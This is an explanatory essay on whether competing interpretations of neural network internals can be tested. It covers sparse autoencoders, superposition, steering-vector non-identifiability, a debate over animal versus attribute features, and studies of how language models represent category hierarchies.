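# Whether competing interpretations of neural network internals make testable predictions

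## What a claim about a network's internals says, and what could test it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network does well on examples, and nobody writes down the steps by which the finished network recognises a face or continues a sentence. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those steps. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as reverse engineering in three stages: take the network apart, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test them.

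The middle stage often produces more than one answer. For example, one researcher might hold that a language model stores "elephant" as a single item, while another holds that it stores size, colour and being an animal separately and combines them to represent an elephant. They may disagree about a fact or only about wording, and they cannot always tell which. The dispute is about a fact if either side expects an observation that the other rules out. When neither does, people tend to appeal to simplicity (Occam's razor) or to philosophical criteria for what counts as representing something, but the question of what anyone could observe comes first.

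### Activations, directions and dictionaries

A network processes its input in layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, the activation, which it passes on to later layers. In a large language model the list has thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose the network writes "is about elephants" along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "is in French" along the direction (0.8, −0.6). For a French text (strength 1) with a lot of elephants in it (strength 2), the activation is

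$$2\,(0.6,\ 0.8) + 1\,(0.8,\ -0.6) = (2,\ 1).$$

A later layer can recover the elephant strength by multiplying each entry of the activation by the matching entry of the elephant direction and adding the products: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The same operation with the French direction gives 1. A feature is a variable like these that, according to an interpretation, the network itself represents or uses. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that activations are sums of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that only the step from features to activation has to be linear. The earlier computation that works out whether a text is about elephants can be arbitrarily complicated.

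But (2, 1) also equals 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), which would give each entry, or neuron, its own meaning. It is also a single step of length √5, about 2.24, along a third direction. We can't choose between these descriptions from one activation, but we might be able to from a thousand. If nearly all of them lie on the elephant line or the French line, we can describe most inputs with one number each using the two slanted directions, but need two using the neurons.

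A dictionary is a set of directions whose weighted sums should reproduce the activations. It may hold more directions than the activation has entries, which is called superposition. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A readout that uses the positive part of $h$ for one feature and the negative part for the other is wrong only when both features are present. If each feature is present independently on 1% of inputs, this readout explains about 99% of the variance in each. The best linear readout explains only 50%, however rare the features are. So a poor score from a linear probe, a linear model trained to predict a property from the activations, does not show that the property is missing.

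In a trained network nobody hands the researcher the dictionary. The usual tool for learning one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder $\phi$ turns an activation $a$ into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Its decoder $\psi$ multiplies each of these numbers by a dictionary direction and adds up the results. One entry of the learned dictionary is a latent, which may or may not match a feature of the network. Training looks for the encoder and decoder that minimise

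$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert a-\psi(\phi(a))\rVert^2\big]+\lambda\,\lVert\phi(a)\rVert_1,$$

in the form that Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give it. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt copy. The second adds up the sizes of the latent values and so rewards sparsity, the use of few latents per input. The number λ sets how much error the SAE will accept in exchange.

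All three descriptions reconstruct the activation (2, 1) perfectly. The sparsity penalty is 3λ for each two-direction dictionary and about 2.24λ for the single combined direction. For this input, the objective is therefore lower with one latent for "French text about elephants", even though the network in the example writes the two properties separately. Over a whole data set, the outcome depends on how often the properties occur together and how many latents the SAE has. Joshi and colleagues make the general point that several dictionaries can reach similar values of the objective, so a low value does not single out one of them.

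Features concern what a network records, while a circuit is a part of the network that carries out one identifiable computation. One well-known circuit, mentioned by Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, is a group of interacting components that picks out the indirect object of a clause. A circuit's read direction is the direction in the activations that its weights respond to. To find out whether a feature or a circuit matters, researchers make an intervention, deliberately changing an activation or a weight and observing the effect on the output. They can set a component to zero (ablation), copy in its value from a run on a different input (activation patching), or add a multiple of some direction to the activation (steering).

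### Three uses of the word "feature"

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of "feature" and thought it wise not to commit to one too early. Lawrence Chan, who used to work in the field, has since identified three ways researchers use the word. When asked for a definition, they tend to say that features are the primitives of the algorithm the network runs, like the variables in the source code of a compiled program. In practice they mostly use the word more loosely, for a salient property of the input that the network represents and that a researcher can manipulate to change the network's behaviour in a sensible way. In much theoretical work, a feature is an assumed input. For example, Elhage and colleagues feed their toy networks lists of numbers in which each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. They define each number as a feature and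 study how the network stores it.

Two researchers can seem to disagree about a network's internals when they are only using the word "feature" differently. Suppose a latent is active on French text, and adding its direction makes a model answer in French. One researcher says the model has a French feature. A colleague says it doesn't, because the model handles French through separate variables for articles, word endings and spelling, and no step of its algorithm uses a single variable for the language. Both can accept every measurement made so far. If "feature" means a property one can manipulate, the first researcher has shown that there is one, and the colleague's claim doesn't contradict this.

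If the first researcher does mean a primitive, the two accounts make different predictions. The circuits for articles, endings and spelling should all share one read direction at this layer, so any change to the layer's record of the language that shifts one of them should shift the others too. On the colleague's account, the circuits have different read directions, and a careful intervention can shift one alone. But claims about primitives are much harder to establish. As far as Chan knows, every feature that anyone can definitively call a primitive comes from a toy model trained on an algorithmic task. Chan thinks people can keep the looser uses as long as they are clear which one they mean.

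### What each kind of observation can separate

A claim is falsifiable if some possible result would prove it wrong. Underdetermination means that incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence equally well. Two interpretations are observationally equivalent for a given kind of observation if they agree on everything that kind of observation can show. An interpretation is identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies the stated criteria given the evidence.

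Whether a test can separate two interpretations depends on what the researcher is able to do. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Sometimes a new input can reveal the difference between two interpretations. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model whose training text contains male doctors but no female doctors and no other men. A neuron that is active on exactly these people could detect doctors, in which case the model may be inferring gender from profession, or it could detect men, in which case it is not. Researchers cannot tell which from the training text, but they can by testing the neuron on a sentence about a female doctor.

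There are five kinds of evidence about a network: inputs and outputs, activations, interventions, weights, and behaviour after further training. Inputs and outputs show what the network computes on the inputs tested, but very little about how it does so. A network that has memorised the multiplication table and one that multiplies give the same answers within the table, but their activations may differ, for instance if only one of them contains the intermediate products.

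Activations show what information is present in a network, but not whether the network uses it. Hu and colleagues cite findings that networks encode linguistic properties their task does not require, and that a probe's accuracy need not reflect the property's importance for behaviour. The claims "the network uses grammatical number here" and "the network encodes grammatical number without using it" can therefore both fit every recorded activation, but they predict different results when someone erases the property. More generally, *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues (2022) that, for almost all causal models, observations alone do not determine the results of interventions.

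Interventions can show that a component matters without showing what it does. The size of the effect can also mislead, since later parts of a network sometimes compensate for an ablation. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason why steering cannot identify a unique direction. To a first approximation, adding $\alpha v$ to an activation changes the output by $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ gives the sensitivity of the output to each entry of the activation. If $v_0$ is a direction that has no effect on the output, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect, and the output alone cannot show which of them is "the honesty direction".

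They also tested this on two language models and five traits, such as politeness and sentiment, using different methods to extract two steering vectors per trait. In the most striking case, sentiment in a Llama model, the vectors were about 123 degrees apart, yet the sentiment scores of the resulting texts differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the test only compares the two vectors with each other, and the scores would also be similar if neither vector changed the trait much. The mathematical argument is sounder, though $J$ varies from prompt to prompt, and later layers may respond on one prompt to a direction they ignore on another.

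A researcher may be able to settle what steering leaves open here by checking whether activations on honest and dishonest prompts differ along $v$ or along $v + v_0$. The five kinds of observation therefore don't form a hierarchy in which each kind includes the ones below it. Two interpretations can predict the same effects of interventions on the output but different activations, or the reverse.

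Anyone who has a network's weights can compute every activation and simulate every intervention. But the algorithm is not obvious from billions of weights, which is why the field exists, and different weights can define equivalent networks. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a word embedding, the layer that turns each word into a list of numbers. Applying an invertible linear transformation $M$ to the embedding and its inverse $M^{-1}$ to the weights that follow leaves the model's output unchanged, but each entry in the list now stands for something else. A claim about what the seventeenth entry means in such a layer therefore has no consequences for the output.

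Even these twin networks may start to behave differently if training resumes. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, and the changes in the two networks match only if $M$ is a pure rotation or reflection. Further training can also provide evidence in ordinary disputes about features. If two skills depend on one shared feature, training that alters the feature to improve one skill should disturb the other, but it need not if the skills depend on separate features.

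### The demand for claims that can fail

Researchers were complaining that interpretability research does not take such risks before there were SAEs for language models. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that much of the field relied on intuition, especially on striking pictures of what a network "looks at" and stories about single neurons. They asked for hypotheses that specify an experiment, the result it should give and the result that would count against the hypothesis. They also wanted hypotheses to address causes rather than just whether something exists, and to include numbers and a baseline.

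They illustrated this by improving a bad hypothesis in steps. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of network function cannot be tested, because nobody knows what result would show it to be false. A second version predicts only that selective neurons exist. This can be checked, but finding some would prove little, since they might do nothing. A better version predicts that ablating selective neurons will lower test accuracy. The strong version predicts that ablating neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons. If the rival is right, removing such a direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

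With that last addition, the hypothesis becomes a test between interpretations. The test still relies on ablation, which removes a neuron from a network that has already learned to work with it. Leavitt and Morcos explain that ablation therefore cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place. To find out, they trained networks with an added penalty on class selectivity, the degree to which a neuron responds to some classes of input more than others. The networks largely worked without selectivity, and in some cases did better.

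*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) also says researchers must set a numerical pass mark before the analysis. Otherwise, they can quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one that succeeds.

By May 2026, when Lee and colleagues took up the question again, researchers had moved from visualising networks to intervening on them. Lee and colleagues judge that causal and mechanistic methods come closer to what Leavitt and Morcos asked for, with hypotheses that range from weakly to moderately falsifiable. They name three faults in these methods. Intervening on a feature often changes several behaviours at once, the same intervention can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several distinct features can appear to drive the same behaviour with no principled way to choose among them. Any of these faults lets a claim survive a bad result, since an unexpected effect may always come from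 some other function of the "same" feature. Lee and colleagues want a stable causal unit, predictable effects and clear criteria for success or failure.

They also grade four families of methods, and none earns a clear pass on all three of their standards.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models (trained to predict through concepts that experts have labelled) | yes | maybe | no |
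| Attention patterns | no | no | no |
| Probing | maybe | yes | maybe |

These grades are a position paper's opinions, not measurements, and they rate methods on a property that belongs to claims. For example, the claim that a latent is active on French text is easy to refute, but the claim that it is the model's concept of French may be impossible to refute until someone says what follows from it.

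In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared each claim's wording with what the method behind it could establish. They found that roughly half the claims allow a stronger reading than the evidence supports. This count depends on taking verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" in their strongest causal sense, and they concede that some authors may use these words out of habit.

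## Animals or attributes: one level of features or two

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, has proposed a thought experiment that states the elephant dispute in definite numbers. In it, a language model has a thousand animal features, such as "elephant", "giraffe" and "parrot". They are sparse, meaning that few of them are present in any one text, and each has its own direction. All thousand directions lie in a fifty-dimensional subspace of the activations. The fifty dimensions correspond to attributes such as size, furriness and tail length, so every animal is also a particular setting of the fifty attributes.

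Some circuits in this model read along the animal directions to look up facts about elephants or parrots. Others read attributes, for instance to work out that a furry animal in the room may be a problem for people with allergies. A few attribute circuits don't involve animals at all, since the model uses the same size direction for houses and economies. Bushnaq concludes that the thousand animals and the fifty attributes are all features of the model, while his critics think only the attributes are.

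### A bunny in two dimensions

The difficulty with having both levels already appears with two attributes and one animal. Let "cute" be the direction (1, 0) and "furry" the direction (0, 1), and let bunny = 0.8 cute + 0.6 furry, which is the direction (0.8, 0.6). When a text mentions a bunny, the activation is (0.8, 0.6). One can describe it as one unit of bunny, or as 0.8 units of cute and 0.6 units of furry. Someone who thinks all three are features might want to put all three in the dictionary with these values, but then the weighted sum is

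$$1\,(0.8,\ 0.6)+0.8\,(1,\ 0)+0.6\,(0,\ 1)=(1.6,\ 1.2),$$

which is twice the activation. Each description is already complete, so adding them counts everything twice. The same happens in the full example. If $f_i$ are the animal directions, $f'_j$ the attribute directions, and $c_i$ and $c'_j$ the values that circuits read along them, then

$$a=\sum_{i=1}^{1000}c_i f_i \quad\text{and}\quad a=\sum_{j=1}^{50}c'_j f'_j,$$

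and the two sums together give $2a$.

Halving all the values makes the sum correct, since half a unit of bunny, 0.4 of cute and 0.3 of furry add up to (0.8, 0.6), but the values no longer match what the model's circuits receive. A circuit that reads along the bunny direction computes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1, where the dictionary has 0.5, and a circuit that reads cuteness gets 0.8, where the dictionary has 0.4. Keeping the original values and making the dictionary's directions half as long fixes the numbers, but a diagram of the computation is still wrong. It shows the bunny circuit getting 0.5 of its input from "bunny", 0.32 from "cute" and 0.18 from "furry", when the circuit reads only one variable.

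With a thousand animals, the choice of dictionary determines which circuits look simple. In a diagram built from animals, the fact-lookup circuits have few connections, but a circuit that reads size has a thousand connections that are individually small but matter together. In a diagram built from attributes, the size circuit is simple, but a circuit that links cats in space to rainbows needs about fifty connections just for "cat". A dictionary that combines animals and attributes makes both kinds of circuit messy. A better encoder would not help, because the circuits determine the values it would have to produce.

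Bushnaq uses the example to separate three assumptions that people often make together: that each feature is a single number, that a circuit can read this number along a direction, and that the activation is the sum of all the features, each multiplied by its direction. The model in the example satisfies the first two and violates the third. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, make a similar distinction within the linear representation hypothesis between linear representation, where the features add up to the activation, and linear accessibility, where a linear readout can recover them. All 1,050 of Bushnaq's features are linearly accessible, but only one set at a time adds up to the activation.

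The example isn't based on a trained network. Bushnaq guesses that in real language models the second assumption mostly holds and the other two don't. He thinks so because a language model seems to consist of a great many circuits, and he sees little reason for them all to use the same set of directions.

### The case for attributes alone

Several commenters on the example objected that the animals are not features. The fifty attribute values fully determine this part of the activation, so "elephant" adds no information. It is a name for attributes that tend to occur together. One commenter compared it to a familiar failure in which an SAE learns one latent for "red triangle" although redness and triangularity vary independently. A good dictionary should contain "red" and "triangle", and by the same reasoning "grey" and "large" rather than "elephant".

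The limits on what the model can represent strengthen the objection. People can think of an elephant that is tiny, pink, furry and trunkless, and can tell it apart from a rabbit with all the same attributes. Bushnaq's model can't, because it represents an elephant only by its attributes. To tell the two apart, it would need a separate label direction for each animal, such as one that marks an elephant whatever it looks like. The critics think that having a concept of an elephant consists in having such a label. One of them acknowledged that a circuit might select "elephant and grey" when it only needed "elephant", because there were no pink elephants in training to correct it.

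Bushnaq accepts that his model has no separate label, but thinks it can still represent unusual elephants. The model can add the "tiny" direction to the elephant direction, and a circuit that reads along the sum can store facts about tiny elephants. The drawback is interference. The elephant direction has length 1 and is spread over fifty attributes, so its typical coefficient on any one of them is about 1/√50, or 0.14. A circuit reading "tiny" therefore picks up an error of about that size from the elephant direction. Similarly, a cute rabbit will register as slightly cuter than cuteness alone would. This doesn't seem strange to Bushnaq, whose own associations seem to work the same way.

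He adds that models whose feature directions are random can't combine features freely either. In fifty dimensions, they can have at most around √50, or about seven, features present at once before the combined errors become serious. This weakens the argument from pink elephants, which requires features to combine more freely than the usual picture of superposition allows. But it doesn't answer the point about the rabbit. If an elephant and a rabbit had identical values on all fifty attributes, their activations would be the same, and no later circuit could tell them apart.

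Bushnaq therefore offered a variant without this weakness. The thousand animals lie in a hundred dimensions, of which fifty correspond to attributes and fifty are random, so each animal has a part of its own that no attribute describes. Bushnaq thinks the same trouble arises, and he is right if the fact-lookup circuits read along the whole animal direction, because adding the animals to the attributes still counts the attribute part twice. But if those circuits read only the random part, a dictionary of a thousand labels and fifty attributes gives every circuit the value it uses, which is what the critics wanted.

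His most general reply concerns the phrase "base unit". Every feature of a network is a combination of neurons, so neurons are base units in that sense too, but nobody thinks this makes them a good description. Some combinations are special because circuits respond to them specifically, and someone who lists only the base units will have trouble even noticing those circuits.

### What each side predicts

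Part of this dispute is about wording. One critic said that a circuit storing the fact that elephants are afraid of mice "really" checks for grey, big, mammal and so on. If every elephant circuit checks the same attributes in the same proportions, the critic is describing Bushnaq's read direction in different words, and the two sides agree about everything in the network as it stands. They disagree about something observable only if the attribute view means that different elephant circuits use different mixtures of attributes. For example, the circuit for ivory might rely mostly on tusks, and the one for fear of mice mostly on size. On that reading, the predictions are as follows.

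| Evidence | Attributes only | Animals and attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Correct facts about each animal | The same |
| Activations | A thousand animals in fifty dimensions | The same |
| Intervention that changes attributes but keeps the elephant reading constant | Some elephant facts change | No elephant fact changes |
| Weights | Elephant circuits have different read directions | Elephant circuits share one read direction |
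| Training on a new fact about elephants | The new circuit reads whichever attributes help | The new circuit reads the elephant direction, or one close to it |

The second row matters most for anyone who uses SAEs. The activations contain both a thousand sparse animals and fifty attributes, and either description reproduces them exactly. A sparsity penalty will tend to favour the animals, just as it favoured a single latent for French text about elephants, but that preference comes from the penalty. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues more generally that decomposing activations on their own is likely to find features of the activations, which help explain their statistical structure, whereas researchers want features of the model, which its computations use. The argument doesn't show that the two kinds of feature always differ, but it does mean that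 neither an SAE with a clean elephant latent nor a larger SAE that splits that latent would settle this dispute.

To try the third row on the bunny, we can add (0.3, −0.4) to its activation. This gives (1.1, 0.2), which is much less furry and somewhat cuter, but the reading along the bunny direction is still 1.1 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1. If the model stores "rabbits live in burrows" and "rabbits moult" in circuits that both read along the bunny direction, neither fact should be affected. If the moulting circuit reads furriness instead, the moulting fact should be affected. Designing this intervention requires a candidate for the bunny direction first.

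The weights give the most direct evidence. Whether two circuits share a read direction doesn't depend on the coordinates used for the activations, since an invertible change of coordinates keeps equal read directions equal. But the circuits have to be found first. Bushnaq would do this by splitting the weights into simple circuits (a method called parameter decomposition), then infer the features from what those circuits read and write. In his example, this would find both the animals and the attributes, because both have circuits that read them.

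### Teaching the model a new fact

The critic who spoke of "grey and big and mammal" proposed testing this by fine-tuning the model on a new fact about animals, such as which of their names score highly in Scrabble. The model might learn this by adding a new attribute direction, "high-scoring in Scrabble". The old circuit for fear of mice would still check only the old attributes, because nothing in the new training data concerns fear, while circuits formed during fine-tuning would check the new attribute as well. The critic concludes that the old and new circuits would then share no elephant variable. In a model with a genuine concept of an elephant, something would remain after every fact about elephants was removed, and both circuits would use it.

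Bushnaq agreed that interpretability tools should watch for this, and that a tool that treated the two read directions as one feature would be bad. But he doubts that the test separates the two kinds of model. An ordinary model with one direction for "elephant" and no meaningful attributes could learn other features correlated with elephants during fine-tuning, and move the elephant direction a little to reduce interference with them. New circuits would read the new direction, while an old circuit may still read the old one. Old and new circuits can therefore read different directions in this model too, so a mismatch does not show that the model lacked a concept of an elephant.

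On a second reading, he thought the critic cared about the kind of difference between the two directions, which is meaningful in the attribute model and just noise in the ordinary one. He doesn't see why this should matter if the tool is precise enough to detect the difference. The difference may be small. If "elephant" is spread evenly over fifty attributes and fine-tuning adds a fifty-first of the same size, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions is √(50/51), or about 0.99 (1 means the same direction). A researcher who only asked whether the circuits share a direction would probably answer yes on either account.

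Neither side ran this test, and predicting the form of the difference could improve it. If the critic is right, the difference should point along the new Scrabble attribute for every animal that scores highly. If Bushnaq's account of the ordinary model is right, it should depend on which features happened to interfere. Either result would show only whether animals have labels of their own. It would not settle whether there are one or two levels of features, because animals have no such labels in the original example and circuits still read the animal directions.

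### Categories in the output layer

The nearest evidence from real models concerns categories like "animal" and "mammal" rather than attributes like size. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies the last step of a language model, which turns the final activation $\ell$ into probabilities for the next word. Each word $y$ has a vector $g(y)$, called its unembedding, and a probability proportional to $e^{\ell\cdot g(y)}$.

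They required that adding a direction for "animal" to the activation make all animal words more likely without changing how likely "dog" is relative to "eagle". A direction that changed this ratio would be a mixture of "animal" and something more specific. Adding a vector $v$ changes the logarithm of the ratio by $v\cdot(g(\text{dog})-g(\text{eagle}))$. This change must be zero, so $v$ has to be orthogonal (at right angles) to the difference between the vectors $g$ of any two animal words. From this they prove that if $v_{\text{animal}}$ and $v_{\text{mammal}}$ are suitably scaled vectors for the two categories, then $v_{\text{animal}}$ is orthogonal to $v_{\text{mammal}}-v_{\text{animal}}$. A mammal vector is then the animal vector plus a part at right angles to it.

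Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B, whose activations have 2,048 entries and whose vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and repeated the main analyses on LLaMA-3-8B. They took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and estimated a vector for each category from 70% of its words. The held-out words scored close to 1 on average, where 1 means full membership, and random words scored close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembeddings among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0. The category vectors therefore apply to words that weren't used to estimate them, unlike a list of the training words.

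They also added the vector for a contrast between two categories to the activation and measured how the log-ratio changed for pairs of words. The vector from plants to animals changed the log-ratio by 5.13 on average for animals against plants, and by only −0.06 for reptiles against mammals. But the standard deviation for reptiles against mammals was 1.22, so many individual pairs moved noticeably. This intervention is also a weaker test than it sounds, because at the last layer no later circuit has to respond. Whatever the text, the effect is exactly the dot product of two vectors the researchers already had. For this analysis, they had also estimated the category vectors from all the words, including the ones they measured.

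The claim about right angles has more problems because it depends on the choice of coordinates, which the model's output doesn't determine. Park and colleagues use whitening, a transformation that spreads the word vectors equally in all directions. In the original coordinates, the parent vectors and the child-minus-parent vectors were not orthogonal. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that right angles should be expected almost everywhere after whitening. They got similar pictures when they ran Park and colleagues' code on made-up categories, one of which grouped toasters, penguins, jelly, cacti and submarines, and when they used an untrained, random unembedding matrix. Joy and sadness were also roughly orthogonal, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

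A four-word case shows how a made-up category can pass. Give "toaster", "penguin", "kiwi" and "tornado" unrelated vectors of length 1, all at right angles. Let the parent category contain all four and the child category only the first two, and represent each category by the average of its words. In coordinates along the four words, the parent is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and the child is (½, ½, 0, 0). The child minus the parent is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), and its dot product with the parent is zero. The words have nothing in common, and the right angle appears only because the child's words are also among the parent's. (Golechha and colleagues represent the categories by sums in their own example, for which this relation fails, but averages repair it.)

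High dimension alone would not produce the same result. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions have a cosine similarity of only about 1/√2048, or 0.02, but the child minus the parent contains the parent with a minus sign. If the parent and child vectors were unrelated and equally long, this difference would have a cosine of about −0.7 with the parent. In one of Park and colleagues' controls, which replaced each parent with a random category, the cosines were indeed far from zero.

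The version of the paper published at ICLR in 2025 includes a control for shared words. Park and colleagues chose a separate random 70% of the words for each category, so that the child's sample was no longer contained in the parent's. The cosines fell to around −0.2 with shuffled unembeddings but stayed close to zero with the real ones. According to a comment on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, an earlier version of the critique, Park and colleagues replied to the critics by pointing to improved shuffling controls. They also argued that joy and sadness need not be opposites in the relevant sense, because some contexts should make both more likely.

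The control is evidence against the objection that all of the geometry is an artefact, but it doesn't address the objection that the original pictures prove little. Together with the held-out words, it is good evidence that animal words in these models share a component that random groups of words do not. But both sides of the animals-and-attributes dispute expect animals to have components in common. Park and colleagues point out that one can describe the same vectors in two ways. The entries "animal", "mammal" and "bird" overlap heavily, while "animal", "mammal minus animal" and "bird minus animal" are cleanly separate, and they call the second list equally interpretable.

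To choose between the lists, we need to know what reads them, and at this layer we do. The weights contain one read direction per word, including one for "elephant", and the category "animal" is a regularity across many such directions. This fits Bushnaq's point that circuits can read whole animals, but it could hardly fail to here, because the model has to give each word its own score.

### Categories in the middle layers

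In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied the middle layers, whose representations later circuits still have to use. They tested four models (Llama with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion) on five hierarchies: places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. Unlike Park and colleagues, they could include names that span several tokens, such as Babe Ruth. They kept only the items whose parent category the model could identify in a multiple-choice question.

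For each level of each hierarchy, they used eight examples to estimate a linear map that approximates the model's own computation from an item to its parent. They inverted the map to get a direction for each parent, such as "part of Asia". They then measured accuracy and what they call causality on branches of the hierarchy that they had not used for training. Accuracy is how often the direction that best matches an item belongs to its true parent. To measure causality, they subtracted the direction for the true parent, added the direction for another, and counted how often the model then gave the second a higher probability. For example, they might try to make the model complete "Paris is part of" with "Germany".

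In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the accuracy for organisms was 0.72, and 57% of the interventions worked. A support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, reached 0.55 and 28%, even though its training data included some of the test data. Averaging the items under each parent gave 0.44 and 18%. Across the hierarchies, accuracy ranged from 0.52 for research topics to 0.93 for organisations, and the share of interventions that worked ranged from 35% for research topics to 67% for places.

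These results support Bushnaq's second assumption, that a linear readout can recover features, for categories in the middle of a network. They also show that an accurate readout may not describe what the network uses. On a set of items that all four models knew, the largest Qwen3 model had an accuracy of 0.80 for organisms, but only 12% of the interventions worked. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations affecting this model's answers may not be linear. Its circuits may instead read the category along a different direction from the one the method found.

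There was a similar gap when the researchers applied a map from one hierarchy to another. Accuracy often stayed fairly high, but the interventions worked much less often, and for some pairs almost never. The directions that affected the output for places, for example, lay in a largely different part of the activation space from those for people. The method worked best when they restricted each map to about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of 3,072 to 5,120. These separate subspaces don't rule out a few general attributes that the model reuses everywhere, as size serves for elephants, houses and economies in Bushnaq's example. The study tested membership of categories, and a model could keep "mammal" and "athlete" apart while using a single direction for size.

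Sakata and colleagues also report that the directions form similar shapes in all five hierarchies. They measured this with a distance between point clouds that compares features such as clusters and loops, so items in one hierarchy don't have to be matched with items in another. The average distance was 1.88 between two hierarchies and 4.87 between a hierarchy and a collection of nouns from ordinary text. This comparison is less well controlled than the others because the researchers applied the inverse linear map and an averaging step to the points for the hierarchies but took the nouns straight from the activations. Some of the difference may come from this processing.

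The interventions have a more basic limitation as evidence about whether there is one level of features or two. Replacing "mammal" with "bird" also changes the attributes that distinguish mammals from birds, such as fur and live birth. The intervention would therefore be expected to succeed whether later circuits use the category as a whole or each attribute separately. To distinguish these possibilities, an intervention would have to change the attributes while keeping the category reading fixed, as with the bunny that became cuter and less furry.

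## Whether dictionary features are indivisible

To test whether a circuit reads "elephant" or "grey" and "large", a researcher first needs candidate directions, which usually come from an SAE. Many researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would list the network's features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say such a list would have to be unique, complete and atomic (no entry breaks down into smaller ones). They call a list with all three properties canonical, and they doubt that SAEs produce one.

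### Splitting, absorption and stitching

The latents change with the size of the dictionary, which is one reason to doubt that they are indivisible. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as ordinary characters) that was replaced in a larger SAE by three latents, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Researchers call this feature splitting. It is harmless if the larger SAE only adds detail that the smaller one had no room for, but a larger dictionary can also match the network's own variables less closely. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn these six features and use two latents for each coloured shape. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Both rebuild the activations perfectly, but the sparsity penalty favours the larger SAE because it uses only one latent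 for each coloured shape.

A related problem is feature absorption. Suppose the activation for the word "lion" contains 3 units each of a "starts with L" direction and a "lion" direction. An SAE with a latent for each direction needs both latents to reconstruct the activation. If the lion latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation alone, and the "starts with L" latent stays inactive even though "lion" starts with L. Someone who relied on that latent would find that it worked for most L-words but failed for a few, for no visible reason.

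Matryoshka SAEs, one attempted remedy, train several nested dictionaries at once. The smallest must reconstruct the activations on its own, so it needs broad latents that still work when narrower ones are added. Because this training builds a hierarchy into the dictionaries, finding a hierarchy in them is weaker evidence that the network itself has one.

Leask and colleagues tested what the extra latents in a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) contribute by moving latents from one SAE into another, a method they call stitching. They mostly used eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, trained on layer 8 activations from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. If adding a latent to a smaller SAE lowers the reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE missed. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had the information, and the combined dictionary counts it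 twice. The researchers can then replace the smaller SAE's corresponding latents with the new one.

The researchers couldn't test every combination, so as a shortcut they counted a latent as new if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were new compared with the smallest. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and its highest similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE was about 0.3. On inputs where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's mean squared error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher.

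So small dictionaries are incomplete, which people who believe in a true list of features can easily accept. It is a bigger problem for them that some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one at once, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square".

### Taking the dictionary apart

If a latent combines simpler features, a second SAE might be able to separate them. This second SAE, called a meta-SAE, is trained on the dictionary directions of the first rather than on activations. Leask and colleagues trained one on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It used about four of its 2,304 meta-latents per direction and explained 55.47% of the variance.

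To test whether the decompositions made sense, they also gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and had it pick that latent's description out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The test was made a little easier because the model had written each meta-latent's description using information about all the latents that meta-latent was active on, including the one to be guessed.

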